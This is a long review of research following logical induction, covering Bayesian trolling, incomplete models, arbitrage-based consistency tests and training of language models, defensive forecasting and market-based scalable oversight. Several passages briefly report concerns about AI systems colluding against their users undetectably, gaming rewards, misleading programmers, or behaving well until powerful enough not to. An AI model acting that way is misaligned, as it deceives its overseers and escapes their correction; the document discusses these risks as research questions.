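Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI and co-authored the BRIA paper, also wrote a sequence of posts called *Implications of Logical Induction*. The posts aim to make the result intuitive and, more speculatively, to use it to question basic principles of probability and decision theory.

In Bayesian theory, a rational person changes her beliefs only by conditioning on something she has observed. A logical inductor's price for a sentence can move from 50 to 60 cents when no relevant theorem has appeared, because the traders have had another day to compute. Demski uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's term "radical probabilism" for the view that such changes can be rational. The logical induction criterion allows these changes as long as no fast trader can profit forever from foreseeing them. Logical induction thus provides a worked model of a reasoner that departs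 from Bayesian updating and still has good long-run properties. For example, Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that it learns to trust its own future beliefs.

Demski's work on trolling starts from a weakness of Bayesian reasoning about proofs. Suppose a mathematician is 50% sure of a conjecture φ, and a troll wants to lower her confidence by telling her only true things. He picks a theorem ψ that she doesn't know is a theorem. She gives it a 50% probability, independent of φ. Since ψ is provable, "φ implies ψ" is provable too, and he proves only this implication to her. She rules out the case where φ is true and ψ is false, which had a probability of 25%. The remaining 75% consists of 25% where φ is true and 50% where it is false, so her confidence in φ drops to 1/3. A second such theorem lowers it to 1/5, and a third to 1/9.

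To raise it again, he picks sentences he can refute and proves to her that they imply φ. He doesn't need to know whether φ is true, and he can raise and lower it as often as he likes.

The troll can't keep a logical inductor's probabilities swinging, whatever order the theorems arrive in, because a trader would profit from the swings. This left open whether a reasoner that updates by Bayes' rule could also resist the troll. Eisenstat found a prior that does, and Demski presented it in the post on an untrollable mathematician. The prior builds on the method of drawing sentences at random and keeping those that don't contradict earlier ones. Because any sentence may come up in the next draw, its probability can't fall below a fixed floor until the proofs so far rule it out. The proof that this prior converges doesn't use the logical induction criterion. Logical induction had shown that convergence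 was possible, and the new prior achieved it by a more traditional method. Demski was still developing the market approach in November 2025, in two posts called "Market Logic".

### Kosoy's incomplete models

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on learning theory for AI alignment, applied the betting method to observations instead of mathematics. A Bayesian hypothesis about a stream of bits has to give a probability for every bit. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits come from a source too complicated for any of the reasoner's hypotheses. Then none of the hypotheses is true, so the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning no longer apply. Kosoy's *incomplete models* can include the rule for the even bits without giving probabilities for the odd ones. Formally, each model is the set of all probability distributions that obey its rule.

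She proved in 2017 that a forecaster can learn from a countable list of such models. If the true source obeys one of them, the forecasts come closer and closer to obeying it. Earlier that year, she had published a generalization of logical induction that replaced logical sentences with a broader mathematical setting. Like logical induction, her forecasting proof combines limited betting strategies and finds prices at which the combination gains almost nothing. An incomplete model resembles a trader that bets only on what the model specifies. This is among the clearest cases outside MIRI's original paper in which the method behind logical induction helps to prove a new theorem, although the theorem isn't about logical uncertainty.

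Incomplete models later led to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions by agents that consider a set of distributions and prepare for the worst one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests it on a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box always holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which may be random, and has an accuracy between 50% and 100%. At 90% accuracy, an agent that always takes only the opaque box averages $9, and an agent that always takes both averages $2. Taking only the opaque box is better when the accuracy is above 55%.

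The infra-Bayesian agent finds the best action when it has full information about the rewards. It doesn't need a logical inductor, because the experimenters put the predictor's dependence on the policy into the agent's model of the world. This avoids the difficulty Garrabrant described, where the agent has to work out from its own uncertain beliefs how its choice relates to the prediction. Kosoy's line of research therefore now continues without the logical induction criterion.

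### Arguments instead of traders

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, works on a related problem. It wants a procedure, which it calls a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of informal arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator should treat quantities as independent until an argument shows otherwise.

The chance that a number N near a billion and N + 2 are both prime can be estimated by presuming independence. Each has a chance of about 1/ln N, or 4.8%, of being prime, which gives 0.23% for both. Arguments that anyone can check then change this estimate. If N is a large prime, it is odd, and so is N + 2, which doubles the estimate to 0.47%. Half of large primes also leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, which makes N + 2 a multiple of 3, whereas only a third of all numbers are multiples of 3. This lowers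 the estimate to 0.35%.

A logical inductor might reach similar probabilities by giving more influence to traders with good records. But it would not explain those probabilities, and the traders' past success would be the only reason to trust them. Christiano and his colleagues want an estimate to depend on the arguments supplied, as a proof checker's verdict depends on the proof. They also want estimates of particular quantities, such as the behaviour of one trained network, while a logical inductor's guarantees apply to infinite sequences of questions. They draw on logical induction for comparison and ideas, but their definitions don't use its criterion.

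### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent theoretical work cites logical induction more often than it builds on it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents it as one way to address a limitation of programs that read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, within its search limit, that its opponent will cooperate. It can't act on a strong but unproved expectation. A logical inductor could provide the degrees of belief needed to do so. The invitation also warns that programs transparent to one another might collude against the people they work for in ways that people can't detect. Logical induction supplies a model of belief here, but no theorem about how programs using it would behave.

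*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that are part of the world they predict. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes, including its own actions, and learns about itself from what it does. It evaluates an action by conditioning on taking it, as Garrabrant's agent does, because this allows cooperation that causal reasoning would exclude. Conditioning also matches how current machine learning models make predictions. The theory uses Bayesian mixtures where Garrabrant used a market, and its basic definitions do not depend on logical induction. Demski and Garrabrant's earlier writing on embedded agents was one of several inspirations.

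*Agents as webs of beliefs*, which sets out a framework by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, uses the market more directly. It assumes that an agent's beliefs are usually consistent with closely related beliefs but not with everything else the agent thinks. A logical inductor can represent this, unlike a single probability distribution, because one trader may keep the prices of φ and "not not φ" close together while no trader has yet connected φ with some distant consequence. The framework uses the market as a model, and no proof depends on the market so far.

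Logical induction would need changes to model scientific reasoning as well. A trader that joins LIA late earns nothing for explaining theorems already on the list, so the problem of old evidence returns.

A recent sequence of LessWrong posts, written under Ngo's mentorship in the MATS research programme, proposes two agendas built on logical induction. One tries to derive the concept of action from a reasoner's beliefs about itself. If a machine carries out some of a predictor's beliefs, the predictor will learn that certain statements come true whenever it expects them to. On this account, those statements are the predictor's actions, and its goals are the likely statements that depend on them. The hope is to derive the actions and payoffs of game theory from beliefs instead of assuming them. One difficulty is that if choice consists of uncertainty about what one will do, a logical inductor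 gradually loses its ability to choose as its prices settle.

The other agenda reinterprets the agent that takes the five. LIA gives more influence to traders near the front of its list, and it satisfies the criterion whatever their order. On this proposal, an agent whose early traders favour the five prefers the five, and the stated utility function doesn't describe that agent. A different order would produce an agent that takes the ten. This may be useful for thinking about how biases in learning give an agent its character, but it doesn't help a designer who wanted the agent to follow the utility function they wrote.

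Both agendas use the market as a model and have yet to produce theorems. By the posts' own account, the algorithm is also a poor model of limited attention, since putting a trader far down the list doesn't save the work of running it. An agent that ignored such a trader altogether might be exploitable. One suggestion is to protect the market only against traders that are simple by some measure, and to list the simplest ones first.

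## Use in machine learning and in safety work on trained models

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in 2016 that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They still hoped that logical induction would provide a recipe for practical methods, as Solomonoff's theory had for ensemble methods. The new methods would use traders that look for inconsistencies in place of experts that make predictions.

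They also expected theorists to use logical inductors in place of the perfectly rational reasoners of game theory and economics. Their third hope was the most relevant to AI safety. Engineers who build a system that reasons about computer programs, or about its own beliefs, will have to take shortcuts, and Garrabrant and his co-authors thought such a system would be easier to make reliable if someone could relate the shortcuts to an ideal method known to behave well. Their precedent was the variational autoencoder, a neural network whose training method can be related to Bayesian inference.

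They also sketched a more direct use. A program working on Goldbach's conjecture with limited computing power might use a partly trained logical inductor to find which other mathematical facts were probably related to the conjecture. The program might sometimes determine that its time was best spent training the inductor further. They called these ideas "purely speculative".

Researchers have since built systems that search a language model's probabilities for contradictions and measure how much a trader could earn from them. This is close to the hope expressed in the 2016 paper, but most of the theory behind these systems predates logical induction.

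### Pricing a contradiction

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted a way to evaluate models that forecast events years away. The accuracy of a forecast about 2028 is still unknown, but evaluators can already check whether it contradicts the model's other forecasts. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, at least one of the forecasts is too high.

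They measure a contradiction by the profit it guarantees to a trader. They imagine a market maker that adjusts its prices with each trade, because a bookmaker who never changed the prices could lose any amount to such a trader. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ receives log p′ − log p dollars if the claim is true, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it is false. In the election example, the trader does best by moving both prices from 60% to 50%. If one of the two parties must win, the trader loses 18.2 cents on the winner and gains 22.3 cents on the loser, a profit of 4.1 cents whichever party wins.

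The score for any set of related forecasts is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee in every outcome logic allows. If a claim has price p and its negation has price q, the score is

−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

When two forecasts should total 100%, a pair of 50% and 51% scores about 0.0001. A pair of 50% and 60% scores about 0.01, which Paleka et al. would count as a failed check. The logarithms raise the score for errors near certainty, so a pair of 89% and 1%, which also misses 100% by ten points, scores about 0.057.

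The test used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All concerned events from the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended. Most of the forecasters, which included versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, answered 5,000 sets of related questions covering ten logical rules. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's arbitrage score with its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

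| Rule | What consistent forecasts satisfy | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | if P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

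The conditional rule's apparent success as a guide to accuracy may be partly luck, because it was the best of ten rules tested on at most fifteen forecasters. Stronger models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly below the correlations for all ten rules together.

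Even OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs in both sets of questions. The models tested are from 2024, and the figures may not hold for their successors.

### Removing contradictions one at a time

The same calculation also corrects forecasts. If a model gives 70% to a question and 40% to a paraphrase of it, the trader's best move is to bring both prices to 55.5%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model a related question and returns the corrected probability.

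The corrected forecasts can still contradict one another. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase, and 70% to a paraphrase of that. Correcting the first forecast with the second gives about 55%, and correcting the second with the third gives about 65%. Repeating the correction can narrow the gap, so the researchers applied it up to four times to GPT-4o-mini.

After four rounds of correcting negations, the share of failed negation checks fell from 43% to 9%. But the average violation over all ten rules rose from 0.030 to 0.046, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Correcting paraphrases instead of negations improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.175. The researchers found no reliable gain in accuracy, or in consistency with rules they had not corrected for.

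Correcting for all ten rules would take 49 calls to a language model per question. Four nested rounds would take 49⁴, or about 5.8 million calls, at an estimated cost of $2,500 per question. LIA sets all prices together, so one correction doesn't undo another, but its search takes far more computation than even the four nested rounds.

The method draws little on logical induction. Paleka and his co-authors build on the Dutch book argument, Robin Hanson's work on automated market makers, and earlier consistency tests of language models, and they don't cite the 2016 paper. At least one of them knew that paper well, having co-written *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024), which ten months earlier had called logical induction the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

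The arbitrage score also measures something different from the logical induction criterion. It penalizes contradictions immediately, whereas a logical inductor may assign badly inconsistent probabilities on any given day and still satisfy the criterion. The score doesn't require the model to learn what is true. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks, but it fails the criterion because a trader could exploit it forever by buying sentences that the deductive process will soon list.

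### Training a model against a trader

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes that a model understands a set of terms to the extent that no trader from a limited class can make a guaranteed profit from its answers. The class is limited by how many claims a trader may combine, not by running time. Dragonevskiy trains language models to avoid such guaranteed losses and credits logical induction with part of the idea. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its largest model has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

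A trader may buy or sell one share in total, split among the claims. If the model gives probabilities p and q to a claim and its negation, the guaranteed profit is |p + q − 1|/2. If both probabilities are 60%, the trader sells half a share of each for a total of 60 cents and later owes 50 cents, for a profit of 10 cents.

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training can produce contradictions even when it works perfectly. Suppose half the writers of the training text believe a claim and half deny it, and that believers wrote 80% of the formal texts but only 20% of the informal ones. A model that has learned these texts exactly will give the claim a probability of 80% when a question is formal and 20% when it is informal. A trader can sell a share in the claim at 80 cents and buy one at 20, keeping 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data would not help, because the model already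 predicts the text as well as possible.

Dragonevskiy argues that how users choose to phrase their questions is no evidence about the claim, in reply to the objection that a model is right to use style because it is evidence about the author. The reply seems right for a system that is supposed to give its own opinion, though someone still has to decide which phrasings mean the same thing.

The first experiment tested four existing models. Dragonevskiy had committed in advance to abandon the project if the median profit was below 5 cents for all of them, and the medians ranged from zero to 2.4 cents. Dragonevskiy later found larger contradictions between question formats in the data. When the 7-billion-parameter model answered the same question as a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false question, the average profit was 6.4 cents, and for 13% of claims it was above 25 cents. The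 model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities but not about the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers. Because this analysis came after the planned test had failed, Dragonevskiy registered new predictions before training anything.

Training adds the trader's profit to the model's loss. In the first attempt, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, contradictions about negation nearly vanished, but two of the four runs ended badly. A model can avoid contradictions by assigning 50% probability to every claim, or by being certain of a consistent set of falsehoods. Dragonevskiy therefore added a calibration penalty, the squared gap between the model's probability and the truth on claims with known answers. A comparison without the trader separates the trader's effect from the penalty's.

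| Training | Profit from negations (median) | Profit from two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 cents | 9.7 cents |
| Facts only | 28.2 cents | 11.6 cents |
| Facts and calibration penalty | 11.8 cents | 13.7 cents |
| Facts, calibration penalty and trader | 0.15 cents | 4.1 cents |

The calibration penalty accounts for part of the improvement on negations, but only the trader reduces contradictions between formats. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with the trader and 83.2% with training on facts alone, so improving consistency did not lower accuracy. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability.

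In another experiment, a small neural network learned to act as the trader. It chose among four real contradictions and four decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim. Without labels showing which were real, it learned to put about 75% of its budget on the real ones, up from about half. Of these experiments, this is the closest to the method Garrabrant and colleagues had in mind, although the network chose from a short list instead of searching freely.

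The method was less reliable on the larger model. It still eliminated contradictions about negation, but it narrowly missed its target for reducing contradictions between formats, and in one of four runs accuracy on facts fell to 51%. The larger model also assigned near-certainty to most of its answers before training, which made it look consistent whether or not they were right. Dragonevskiy says the method does not address factual hallucination.

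Logical induction is credited with the general idea that rational beliefs are those a limited trader can't exploit. The definitions use finite sets of claims and immediate profits, and the main proofs rest on older results about coherence. The experiments could have been the same if logical induction had never existed.

### Calibration with a finite-time bound

Some forecasting methods older than logical induction guarantee calibration within a stated number of steps. One is defensive forecasting, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced in 2005. It relies on the same kind of continuity argument as LIA's MarketMaker.

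Each day, the forecaster announces a probability for a new yes-or-no event and then learns the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. The day's error is the outcome minus the forecast. One version of the method chooses the next forecast as follows:

1. For each possible forecast p, add up the past errors, giving more weight to days when the forecast was close to p. The weight follows a bell curve and equals 1 when the two forecasts are the same. Call the total S(p). If it is positive, events with forecasts near p have happened too often.
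2. If S(0) is zero or negative, forecast 0. Otherwise, if S(1) is zero or positive, forecast 1.
3. In the remaining case, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since it is continuous, it is zero somewhere in between, and the forecaster announces that probability.

One can read S(p) as the order of a trader who buys when past forecasts near p were too low and sells when they were too high. The trader's gain is S(p) times the day's error. The gain is zero in step 3 and can't be positive in step 2, because the error is never negative after a forecast of 0 and never positive after a forecast of 1.

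The error bound follows from a sum over all pairs of days, including each day paired with itself. Each pair contributes the product of its two errors and the weight for its two forecasts. A new day with forecast p and error e adds 2e·S(p) + e² to the sum. The first term is never positive and the second is at most 1, so the sum is at most N after N days. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total weighted error near any forecast is then at most √N.

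For example, after 10,000 days the bound is 100. If the forecaster said 30% on 4,000 of those days and nothing close to 30% on the others, the events happened on between 27.5% and 32.5% of the 4,000 days. The early forecasts can still be absurd, since the method starts by forecasting 0 and, if the first event happens, forecasts 1 for the second.

This bound depends on the forecaster learning each outcome before making the next forecast, whereas a logical inductor may never receive a proof. Calibration is also a weaker goal, since a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated for events that alternate between yes and no but misses the obvious pattern.

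Multicalibration, introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. Outcome indistinguishability, introduced in 2021, requires that no test from a chosen class can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. The class of tests plays much the same role as the class of efficient traders in logical induction, but multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability both came from research on fairness in automated prediction, not logical uncertainty.

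### Trained models and unproved mathematics

Contradictory forecasts can reveal poor calibration even when nobody knows the answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to each of 500 claims and also to each claim's negation. Exactly half of these 1,000 statements are true, so the model's forecasts are ten percentage points too high on average. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, a paper from October 2026, pursues calibration guarantees based on this kind of reasoning. Its reference list includes both the arbitrage tests described above and research on indistinguishability.

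This approach suits unproved mathematics, where the answers aren't known. But it can only expose errors, so a model that gave the Riemann hypothesis 2% and its negation 98% would pass the check because the two sum to 100%, however poor its reasons.

The experiments by Paleka and Dragonevskiy do not settle whether trained models handle logical uncertainty well, because their questions were about news events, everyday facts and invented objects. Dragonevskiy came closest to testing deduction by giving the small model chains of comparisons and asking what followed. It answered 73% correctly before training and 94% after training on facts alone, but these figures don't measure whether its probabilities were reasonable when it was unsure.

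A direct test could use claims that a slow program can settle, such as statements about distant digits of pi or the outputs of long computations. Researchers would record the model's probabilities without letting it run the program, and then compute the answers. Repeating the test with more time for reasoning would show whether the probabilities improve before the model can work out the answer. Logical inductors can do this in the limit, and a trained model might do it well enough to be useful without satisfying the logical induction criterion.

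### Markets for overseeing AI systems

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists seven proposed methods, including debate between models and market making, which it credits to a 2020 proposal by Hubinger. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes market making as a system that posts prices for claims, which models buy or sell according to their beliefs until the price reflects their collective opinion. It reports a full implementation, whereas earlier work was mostly a toy version by Cameron Holmes. It also lists unsolved problems, such as protecting the market maker from false claims and designing rewards that models can't game. The demonstration in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compared debate with two other methods, but not with market making.

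The resemblance to logical induction is limited. LIA relies on the deductive process to take influence away from mistaken traders, but a market on whether an AI system's plan is safe may have no such process. If nothing settles the bets independently, the price may reflect what participants find persuasive, and the proof that LIA can't be exploited doesn't apply.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh address part of this problem with a market for claims that no single observation can settle. They turn each bet into a game. The owner of a share in "some number has property A" may choose a finite list of numbers and exchange the share for one in "one of these numbers has property A". For a claim about all numbers, the opponent chooses the list. For the twin prime conjecture, the opponent might name 1,000, and the owner would have to find a larger pair of twin primes. The owner could win a dollar by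 answering with 1,019 and 1,021, which a computer can check.

They offer this construction, which they call "very theoretical", as an alternative to logical induction, though they borrow its use of polynomial-time programs as traders. One of their objections is that logical induction doesn't account for the relation between the claim that a particular number has a property and the claim that some number has it. This is only partly right. In the limit, a logical inductor never gives the particular claim a higher probability than the general one, but it needn't satisfy Gaifman's stronger condition. A drawback of their own market is that its prices reflect what traders would pay to play the game, which depends on how well the traders can find examples as well as on whether the claim is true.

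*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a user who consults several AI models with different faults, and shows how competition between them can give her much of the benefit of a perfectly aligned model. It assumes that she draws correct conclusions from what the models tell her and that the models reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute. The analysis therefore still relies on the idealized reasoners that Garrabrant and colleagues hoped to replace.

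### An ideal that a test can measure

The third hope from 2016 was for an ideal that engineers could relate practical systems to. The logical induction criterion can't fill this role directly, because no finite test can show that a model satisfies it. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) would need a measure that gives a result after a limited number of questions.

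The profit that Dragonevskiy measures relates a model to an ideal, which is a coherent set of probabilities. When traders may combine any number of claims, the largest guaranteed profit equals the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. Distance here means the largest change to any single probability. For example, if a model gives 60% to both a claim and its negation, the nearest coherent probabilities are 50% and 50%, so the distance and the profit are both 0.1.

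But the ideal here is ordinary coherence over a finite set of claims, the standard that logical induction was meant to relax. Checking it in full is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Dragonevskiy therefore limits how many claims a trader may combine. This makes the test practical to run, but a model that passes may still have contradictions among larger sets of claims. To use logical induction as the ideal instead, someone would have to prove that a model's score on a finite test limits how much efficient traders could earn from its later answers.

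## Explanations for the gap and the lesson each would support

Little of the later work on agents or language models depends on the 2016 result. Critics and defenders of MIRI's research have suggested several reasons. Logical induction may guarantee too little in finite time, or it may solve a problem that builders of AI systems did not have. It may also be one part of a theory that nobody finished, or too few people may have worked on it. These explanations lead to different advice about which mathematical problems alignment researchers should choose, and more than one could be true.

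### Guarantees without a deadline

The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" for Open Philanthropy doubted that the long-run behaviour of such systems was the right thing to study, and wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably. Soares agreed that this was a good question to focus on, but thought the machine learning community was already well placed to work on it. He expected MIRI to add more by working on problems others would neglect.

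*Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, by a blogger named Rob, opened a debate about a more technical version of the objection. Suppose each trader exploits one kind of mistake. LIA eventually stops making each of these mistakes, but on any given day it includes only finitely many traders, and it may still be making every mistake that the remaining traders would exploit. Rob compared two ways to find where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method follows the slope of the curve and usually gets close within a few steps. Trying every fraction in an arbitrary order would also get as close as desired eventually, but it is useless as a method.

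He also imagined a version of LIA that stops admitting traders after some astronomically large number of days. It would no longer satisfy the logical induction criterion, because it would ignore infinitely many traders, but its prices would match the original's for longer than anyone will live. Rob argued that if LIA's prices turned out to be good in practice, the criterion would not be the reason.

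Vanessa Kosoy, whose theory of incomplete models uses a similar construction, accepted that the guarantee is too weak on its own, but argued that no learner can learn every pattern by a single deadline. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for the first million observations, nobody can tell them apart before then, and Bayesian inference has the same limitation. She pointed out that a paper by Blackwell and Dubins on how Bayesians with different starting beliefs come to agree also gives no rates of convergence, yet has more than 500 citations. She also noted that her construction limits how much each gambler can win, and therefore roughly how many mistakes the forecaster can make.

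LIA has a limit of this kind, and a trader can reach it much sooner than its size suggests. The tenth trader on LIA's list, with a budget of $5, can never be more than $98,304 ahead. If it always bets the same amount and gains ten cents a day, it can keep gaining for nearly 2,700 years before it reaches the limit. But if it reinvests its winnings and gains 10% on its capital with each settled bet, it reaches the limit after 104 bets. At the same rate, the thousandth trader, with a budget of $1 and a limit of 302 digits, needs only about 7,300 bets.

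These figures apply only if the bets settle quickly and the trader is near the front of the list. A strategy that takes 800 bits to write down, about 100 characters of text, could be anywhere up to place 2^800. LIA halves a trader's weight with each place, so even with reinvestment, the number of bets could have more than 240 digits. Kosoy suggested weighting traders by the length of their programs, as Solomonoff's theory does. If each extra bit halved the weight, an 800-bit trader with a budget of $1 would need only about 5,800 bets. This would reduce the number of mistakes, but LIA would have to run all of the roughly 2^800 programs of that length from early on, which is computationally impossible.

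Kosoy expected efficient versions of logical induction to exist for some large natural class of problems, though nobody had found them. Another participant was less hopeful about mathematics. No program can compute when a logical inductor's prices will have settled, so he thought even a fast approximation might never run for enough days to be trusted.

### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

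Solomonoff induction is a useful test because it is even less practical than LIA. No program can compute it. Yet Garrabrant and colleagues credited it with providing a recipe for ensemble methods, and two accomplished machine learning researchers told Daniel Dewey that AIXI, which builds on it, was a source of inspiration. If they are right, an infeasible ideal can still influence practice.

But the influence may be small. Dewey found no case of anyone using a theory of this kind to predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system. Soares thought AIXI's influence was limited partly because it combined ideas the field already had, such as penalising complexity and searching trees of possible moves. Engineers might well have averaged the predictions of several models without Solomonoff's work.

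The mathematics around Solomonoff's theory has also improved. One simple method for learning from observations is to list the candidate rules and predict with the first one that fits everything seen so far. If the fiftieth rule is correct, this method makes at most 49 mistakes. The number of mistakes is always finite, but no single limit holds for every rule on an infinite list, which is the same weakness Rob found in logical induction.

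*When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2024) shows that a learner can be sure of making only finitely many mistakes exactly when the set of possible rules is a countable union of classes, each learnable with a fixed limit on mistakes. If the data need not follow any of the rules, the learner's excess mistakes over T predictions, compared with the best rule, grow as √T, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This refinement came about 60 years after Solomonoff published his theory in 1964.

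The comparison suggests that infeasibility alone does not explain the gap. A limit theorem can lead to a useful theory if researchers connect it to a setting where they can count errors. For logical induction, this might mean proving bounds for a small class of traders and for sentences that a known procedure proves or disproves by a known time. If the main problem is that logical induction's guarantees have no deadlines, formal researchers should decide early what error they hope to guarantee after a given number of steps. Defensive forecasting has such a bound, but only for calibration and only if every outcome arrives promptly.

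### A question that builders did not have

Better bounds would not help if builders of AI systems had no use for the answer. Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016 generally did not think solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for safety, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Some thought solutions could be beneficial but would be hard to reach. Paul Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

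Dewey set out the case in more detail in 2017, writing about what MIRI called highly reliable agent design. This part of agent foundations, which includes logical uncertainty, tries to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for the work, but did not find the results persuasive or faithful to MIRI's views. In the simple version he used instead, people may be unable to correct an advanced AI system once it is capable enough. If its designers lack a satisfying account of how it should reason, they will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so they should understand reasoning properly first.

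Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he mainly doubted that an axiomatic theory would apply to the systems people build. Few researchers thought it promising to relate modern AI systems to such theories, and those who tried had generally learned little. A practical approximation might also lose most of the properties that made the ideal attractive. Dewey gave the example of a neural network that learns to predict its future inputs. Describing it as an approximation of Solomonoff induction might be possible but useless for understanding how the network works or could fail.

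He also took the shortage of strong advocates among AI researchers as evidence. MIRI's unusual style and its distance from universities might explain the shortage. He thought something similar had happened to its work on decision theory, which he considered a significant advance that professional philosophers had neglected. But a few philosophers who had studied that work closely rated it highly, and he knew of no comparable group for highly reliable agent design. The enthusiastic review that led to Open Philanthropy's second grant weakens this point a little, though it came from only one researcher.

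Finally, Dewey thought a different approach looked better, in which developers train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of, and to check with people in unfamiliar situations. He relied on Christiano's argument that such a system does not need a perfect model of human values, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed. If the lack of a deeper theory caused problems, Dewey expected some of them to appear in weaker systems, where researchers could notice them and respond. He admitted that researchers would not catch every failure this way, since a system might behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to.

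He roughly estimated a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help researchers build aligned systems if they had done little other alignment research, and a 10% chance after allowing for other research. He named logical uncertainty as one of the topics that might prove necessary, although he thought this unlikely. He still wanted some of the work to continue, because few others would fund it and because MIRI's researchers, whose judgement he respected, were much more optimistic than he was.

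Soares accepted most of Dewey's summary but changed the emphasis. He was worried about design choices that look small early on and make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. He did not expect most design flaws to cause catastrophe, since a serious flaw would usually just stop the system from working.

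Soares repeated his argument that designers will need a general understanding of how a system reasons, including how it reasons about the consequences of what it knows. He added that MIRI studied logical uncertainty for this reason, rather than to prevent one particular failure. When Dewey asked for examples of failures that the work addressed, MIRI's side mentioned a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers, but conceded that open problems usually don't correspond simply to individual failures.

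This reply makes the claim hard to test. A general understanding could help with many failures, but so could other kinds of research, and the reply gives no way to tell whether logical induction has helped. Dewey suggested the better test of applying early results from the theory to current AI systems. He thought such attempts would be very informative and were most likely to make him more optimistic. Researchers have since found that language models assign contradictory probabilities, so trained systems do have a problem of the kind logical induction addresses. But the researchers measured the contradictions mainly with older tools, which supports a narrower version of Dewey's doubt, that people building AI systems can work on the problem without logical induction.

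Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a senior researcher at MIRI, made a related point before the 2016 reviews, in comments that Soares published with his own. He expected the techniques that people eventually use in a safe AI to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. He saw complicated proofs as a sign that researchers were still "flailing around" in a confusing subject, and he did not expect the complicated parts to carry over to real systems. By this standard, the useful part of logical induction would be the idea of judging a reasoner by whether a fast critic can keep finding fault with it. Oesterheld and colleagues adopted that idea without the rest of logical induction.

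If builders had no use for the result, formal researchers should start from an observed failure, as the work on double Q-learning did, or at least test each early result on an existing system.

### One part of an unfinished theory

MIRI never expected logical induction to be useful alone. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists logical uncertainty, the problem logical induction addresses, as one of four topics under highly reliable agent designs. The others are realistic models of the world, decision theory and Vingean reflection, which concerns how an agent can trust a more capable agent that it cannot simulate. The agenda also covers designs that tolerate errors and ways to specify human values. On this view, logical induction should not be judged by what it has done for safety on its own, because it was meant to work together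 with progress on these other problems.

In 2015, Soares set MIRI the ambitious goal of developing a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020. AIXI chooses its actions as if it stood outside the world it observes. The naturalized version would be a theory of an ideal agent that runs on a computer inside that world. Soares called logical induction a promising step, but was unsure how far it and MIRI's other formalisms could go towards a general theory.

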